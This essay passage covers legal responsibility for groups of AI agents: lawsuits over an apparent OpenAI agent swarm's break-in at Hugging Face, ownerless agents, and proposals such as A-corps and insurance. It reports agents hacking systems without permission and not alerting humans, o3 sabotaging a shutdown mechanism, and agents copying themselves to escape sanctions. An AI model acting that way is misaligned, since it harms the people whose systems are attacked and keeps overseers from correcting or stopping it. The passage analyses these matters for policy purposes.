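Hugging Face's chief executive said on July 31 that his company would not take legal action at that time. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California on September 29. LASST claims that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's employees or officers knowingly caused this or were wilfully blind to it, so its case does not depend only on what the agents knew. California's AB 316 already prevents OpenAI from arguing that the AI acted on its own.

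Hugging Face is not a party to the suit, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. LASST claims it was harmed by having to divert resources to informing regulators and the public about the attack. It wants a court order against further break-ins and unsafe development. An OpenAI spokesman called the suit "completely without merit", according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. In the same week, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless a third party has approved its safeguards. His filing cites the Hugging Face attack among others, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

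On November 16 California became the first state to sue over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* extends responsibility to the company as a whole. It refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", rejects the term "rogue" AI and blames a company culture that puts growth and speed before safety. It says OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

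OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That is compatible with California's claim, because a company can fail to prevent foreseeable actions that nobody ordered. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It wants court orders, the return of any improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

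None of these plaintiffs needs to show that the agents formed a group agent. They could all sue OpenAI because it had identified the agents as its own. Such a suit would not be possible if the agents had no known owner.

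## Groups of AI agents without the controls that bind firms

Blaming a firm is useful because other people can make the firm respond. If the hospital loses a lawsuit over the January discharges, the court can take its money. An inspector can visit its wards, and a nurse who thinks the next discharge rule is dangerous can refuse to follow it. A group of AI agents could do similar harm with few or none of these controls in place.

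### Six controls on a firm

A firm has a registered identity, so victims know whom to sue, and a judgment still binds the firm after half its staff have left. It also has assets that a court can take, so breaking the law can cost it more than obeying. Its officers risk prison or the end of their careers, which matters most when the firm is nearly bankrupt and another fine would make no difference. Inspectors can demand its records and question its staff. A court or government can dissolve it or withdraw its licence.

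Employees provide a further control, because a firm can do very little without people to carry out its plans, and any of them may refuse or report what is going on. Suppose an illegal plan needs 50 employees, each with an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If 50 copies of one AI model did the work instead, their choices would be far from independent. In the extreme case where each copy has the same 2% chance but all 50 always act alike, the chance of a report is only 2%. The similarity could also help, because if a developer trained the model to report such plans reliably, all 50 copies would do so.

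### Three kinds of AI group

A hospital that runs its own agents is the simplest case, because one known firm is responsible for all of them. In the blood thinner case, the agents belonged to three companies, X, Y and Z. A third kind of group has no traceable owner.

In an invented example of such a group, a retired pharmacist builds an agent that buys medicines for small clinics, and rents a server for it under a false name. The agent earns a commission on each order, pays for the server from its own digital wallet, and starts several copies of itself to handle the work. The pharmacist dies in March, and nobody connects him with the agents. In November a manufacturer doubles the strength of a tablet. The agents keep ordering and labelling it as before, and 12 patients fall ill. Their treatment costs €300,000, but the wallet holds only €20,000. The example builds on one in *A Pragmatic View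 of AI Personhood*, where Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that pays its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner's death. They point out that such a system can become harmful without changing, because the world around it changes.

The table shows which controls survive in each kind of group.

| Control | One known firm | Many owners | No owner |
|---|---|---|---|
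| Registered identity | The firm's | Each owner's, if records link the agents to their owners | None |
| Assets to take | The firm's | Each owner's, after a dispute over shares | The wallet, if a court can reach it |
| Officers to punish | Yes | Yes, but none in charge of the whole group | None |
| Inspection | Yes | Each firm's records, but perhaps not the exchanges between firms | Only what server companies, banks and customers hold |
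| Dissolution | Yes | Each owner can withdraw its own agents | Only by cutting off every copy |
| Members who refuse or report | The remaining staff, and perhaps some agents | Staff who each see one part | Perhaps some agents |

When one firm owns the agents, all the legal controls still apply to the firm, so a court can fine it as before. But a firm that replaces most of its staff with agents weakens its internal control, because it loses many of the people who might have objected and the agents may not object in their place. In the attack on Hugging Face, very few agents refused to take part and none alerted a human.

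When a system has many owners, each firm controls only its own part. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. Reid and colleagues find that, at each step, the available controls depend less on each organisation and more on shared rules and public infrastructure. For example, X could test its own agent thoroughly and still have no power to test the courier agent that Y's agent picked. Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, so even their open-internet case is better supervised than the pharmacist's group.

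Lopez (2026), founder of the AI Rights Institute, writes in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that nobody has yet documented an AI system that has secured its own money, copied itself to an independent server and cut its ties to any owner, but argues that no technical barrier prevents it. Recent efforts to make agents accountable mostly depend on finding an owner. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1 would make the companies behind AI agents liable when those agents hack other people's systems. The Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project on November 10, is meant to help people trace an agent to whoever launched it, much as domain names and security certificates help them check who runs a website. Neither the bill nor the service would help the 12 patients if the only name behind the agents was false.

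### Firms that escape control

Firms escape these controls too. Their owners can hide behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. A subsidiary can pass its profits to its parent and go bankrupt when its victims sue. A bank may be so large that the government won't risk closing it.

Size is as much a problem for AI groups as for firms. Leibo and colleagues compare an AI system that directs payments or runs an important supply chain to a bank that is "too big to fail". If hundreds of clinics relied on the pharmacist's agents, switching them off could leave more patients without medicine than the mislabelled tablets had harmed.

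Bankruptcy and shell companies are also familiar problems, but AI agents make them much worse. Leibo and colleagues liken an agent that copies itself and obtains new credentials to a "phoenix company", which a failed firm's owners set up to continue the business without its debts. The owners have to register the new company and usually open a bank account, and each step leaves evidence, but an agent can copy itself in moments. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) say in *How to Count AIs* that starting another instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or creating a corporate one.

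Groups of AI agents differ from firms most clearly in having no officers or employees. An investigator who finds a fraudster can have him arrested however many shell companies he uses, and his accountant may inform on him before then. The pharmacist's group has nobody to arrest. Still, a company with hidden owners, no staff and no money is about as hard to control as those agents, while a registered AI group with a known owner and plenty of money could be easier to control. A regulator should therefore ask which of the six controls apply to a group before asking whether it consists of people or machines.

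### The identity problem

Even a regulator with the power to sanction AI agents would have to work out which one to sanction. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's models and send out a cluster of cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. According to the log, an agent with a particular build number approved this. Nobody claims that agent, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

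Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity links an AI's act to the human behind it, so a court can consider whether that person was careless. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with its own consistent goals. They think the law needs both, because even a careful owner can't check everything an agent does. When a shop assistant attacks a customer, the law can punish the assistant as well as the shop, and Arbel and colleagues want a similar option for AI agents.

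A sanction works on an agent only if it affects something that matters to the agent's goals. Arbel and colleagues explain this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty does won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, and only punishing both will deter them. The law therefore has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as a single agent in the second.

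Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair. If the 17 copies share one goal, deleting one barely affects the group's ability to pursue it. If each copy pursues its own user's request, deleting all 17 removes 16 that may have done nothing wrong. Sanctioning the underlying model would be even less targeted, because thousands of unrelated customers may be using it.

Arbel and colleagues report tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the instructions said that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care what happens to their copies. But the models may simply have reacted to a more dramatic instruction, so the result is a weak basis for deciding which copies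 to count as one agent.

Agents are also hard to identify over time. A developer can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one by one, and it is unclear at what point it becomes a different agent. Other agents exist only for a single task and are gone before anyone discovers the harm. Researchers can't yet settle questions of identity by looking inside a model, because they understand too little about how it represents its goals.

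### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid these puzzles with a new kind of legal person, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. If the pharmacist had used one, it would have worked as follows.

1. **Formation.** The pharmacist registers the A-corp and discloses that he owns it. The registry gives it a unique number. If he sells it, the sale takes effect only when the registry records it.
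2. **Control.** He gives an AI manager a private digital key. The manager can use it to issue limited permissions to other agents, such as one to spend up to €100 on deliveries before Friday. A supplier checks each agent's permission against the registry before accepting an order.
3. **Property.** The A-corp holds the money, the stock, the contracts and the computing power in its own name.
4. **Lawsuits.** The patients sue the A-corp. It is responsible for every act that carries its digital signature, and it can't blame a rogue agent inside it, because the law recognises no smaller unit.
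5. **The owner's share.** The pharmacist normally loses only what he invested. He could owe more if he left the A-corp with too little money, mixed its money with his own or used it for fraud. He would also be liable if he ordered the wrong or was careless in creating the AI system.

The A-corp supplies thin identity through its registered owner. The argument that it also supplies thick identity is more speculative. It assumes that agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. Suppose an AI manager wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul, but another agent prefers Copenhagen. If the manager gives that agent full access to the A-corp's account, the money may go on the wrong ticket. The manager therefore has a reason to limit the agent to comparing taxi prices until it has proved reliable. Managers that share power carelessly will waste their A-corps' money and go out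 of business. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with consistent goals, which would take care to avoid damages.

This is a prediction about how markets would work. Badly organised A-corps would disappear only after making mistakes, some of which would injure people. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which readers can see language models change their choices as legal penalties change. The simulation supports the claim that models respond to incentives they are told about, but not the larger claim that groups of them will organise themselves into consistent agents.

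Arbel and colleagues also doubt that enough people would use A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its registration beforehand, and a money launderer would rather not know whom he is dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that act in public to work through A-corps, require businesses to check the agents' credentials, and perhaps make businesses that fail to check share the liability. Under those rules, the clinics would have had to refuse the pharmacist's unregistered agents. So the A-corp could prevent many agents from becoming ownerless, but it would do little to control those already operating outside the system.

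### Personhood in parts, deposits and insurance

Leibo and colleagues go further and would let the law treat an agent without an owner as a person. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. An agent could be allowed to make contracts and required to pay damages without being given a vote, and nobody would need to decide whether it was conscious.

Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is the arrest of ships. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies. Maritime law therefore lets a claimant sue the ship itself, and a court can seize the ship and sell it if the owner doesn't appear. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or order someone to stop its software. They considered the simpler rule that every agent must have a human sponsor, but sponsors die or hide, and those who can be found may argue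 that they could not foresee what the agent did.

To make sanctions effective, they suggest giving each agent something to lose. Roman slave owners could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to do business with, and the owner's liability was capped at its value. An AI agent could likewise be required to have registered capital or insurance before it trades. Registrars could also record which agent created which, and put an agent on probation if its creator had been sanctioned. Copying itself would then be a less useful way for an agent to escape a bad record, if the copy had to register.

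*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on the marketplace where agents meet. Every agent, and any agent it helped to create, would need a digital identity linked to a verified legal owner. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would put a deposit into a separate account. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or an insurance pool. For harm that a whole group causes, the paper calls for structures similar to those in company law, which can hold a firm liable without dividing the fault among its employees. It does not work out who would own such a group or how much money the group would need. In the case of the blood thinners, X, Y and Z would first have to agree that their three agents formed one group.

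Compulsory insurance would be more direct, because it can pay victims even when the agents have no money left. Tomašev and colleagues would also use it to keep dangerous agents out, since an insurer can refuse to cover an agent with poor safeguards or charge more for a riskier job. But a higher premium after an accident deters an agent only if the insurer can recognise it the following year. The identity problem therefore arises here too, because the agent may be able to return as a new copy with a clean record. Insurance also has to continue after the owner dies. The pharmacist's policy would have lapsed after his death unless the agents had kept up the payments, so the server company would have needed to check that they were still covered.

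### The case against an AI legal person

Legal personhood could protect the people who make and own AI systems from liability. Suppose the pharmacist's A-corp had earned €220,000 and he had taken out €200,000 before the tablets changed. The patients could collect the remaining €20,000 from the A-corp, but to get the rest they would have to persuade a court that he had taken too much or had been careless himself. If he had owned the agents directly, the patients could have claimed against everything he had, although they would still have needed legal grounds to hold him liable.

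The law professor Lynn LoPucki would ban businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that their registry makes owners visible, that courts should be quick to hold owners personally liable when they abuse an A-corp, and that limited liability would encourage people to register. They add that the law could remove the limit if it proved too generous. It would be safer to hold owners fully liable until they show that the A-corp has enough capital or insurance. Argentina's 2026 proposal for AI-run companies should face the same scrutiny over whether each company must name a human owner, how much money it must keep, and who pays when that runs out.

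A second objection is that a sanction does not deter an entity with nothing to lose. Leibo and colleagues report an argument by Salib and Goldstein that this is a reason to give AI systems property, since an agent with property can lose it. But the agent would need enough property for the possible loss to deter it. Suppose that an A-corp could save €30,000 by skipping a safety check, but that doing so would create a 10% chance of causing €1 million of harm, which it would have to pay for. If the A-corp owns only €50,000, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is €5,000, which is less than it saves by skipping the check. It would need more than €300,000 at risk before the check became worthwhile. Full insurance would compensate the victims, but it would weaken the A-corp's reason to be careful unless the insurer demanded the check.

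The threat of losing property also fails to deter an agent that can achieve its goal in one act. If an agent's only goal is to publish a stolen file, losing its money afterwards doesn't matter to it. An agent that expects a lawsuit might also move its money to a copy outside the registry. Arbel and colleagues answer that unregistered agents would find it hard to buy computing power from legitimate sellers. That depends on how many sellers check registration, and one that doesn't might be enough to supply these agents.

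*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes recognising the power of AI systems without making them persons. It treats certain AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among the four. This could help a legislature notice where power has moved, but it would not by itself give an injured patient anyone to sue.

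### Blame, shutdown and compensation without an owner

Ownerless agents raise three separate questions: whether they deserve blame, whether anyone can stop them, and who should compensate their victims. A legislature that tries to settle all three by making the agents legal persons will probably get at least one wrong.

Blame is the hardest to justify. The pharmacist's group contains no people, so it could deserve blame only if the agents themselves could judge right and wrong and act on that judgement. A patient could test this by writing to them. If they then stopped selling the tablets and warned the other clinics, giving up their commission to do so, that would be some evidence that moral reasons could guide them. Making them legal persons would not add to that evidence. Although the pharmacist can no longer answer the patients, they have better grounds for blaming him, because he left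 a medical business running under a false name with no way for anyone to supervise it.

A server company can stop an agent by suspending its account, whether or not the agent understands right and wrong or can be blamed. But the comparison with ships is weakest here, because a ship has one hull and must eventually enter a port. Agents can have many copies, and their closest equivalent to ports is the companies that supply them with computing power, AI models and payment services. Leibo and colleagues point out that only a few firms train the most expensive models, and those firms could refuse to serve agents on a list of offenders. They compare this to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender. Refusing service would work less well against agents that run a freely available model on a rented server.

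Tomašev and colleagues note that stopping one agent is not enough if it has passed work to others, so someone must keep track of every task it has handed on. They also want a safe way to restart agents after a mistaken shutdown. A court can reasonably order a pause on weaker evidence than it would need for permanent deletion, provided the pause preserves the agents' memory and is easy to reverse. The clinics would need time to find another supplier in either case.

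If a court could seize the €20,000 in the wallet, the 12 patients could share it as compensation, but they would still be €280,000 short. They might sue the clinics for buying medicines from a supplier nobody had checked. If the law required server companies to verify their customers, they might also have a claim against the company that accepted a false name. If everyone had taken reasonable care, only insurance or a fund like the one Beckers and Teubner propose would cover the loss. It would make sense for the companies that sell computing power and AI models to contribute, because they earn money from ownerless agents and are among the few parties able to cut them off. The fund should charge companies more if they do not check who their customers are.
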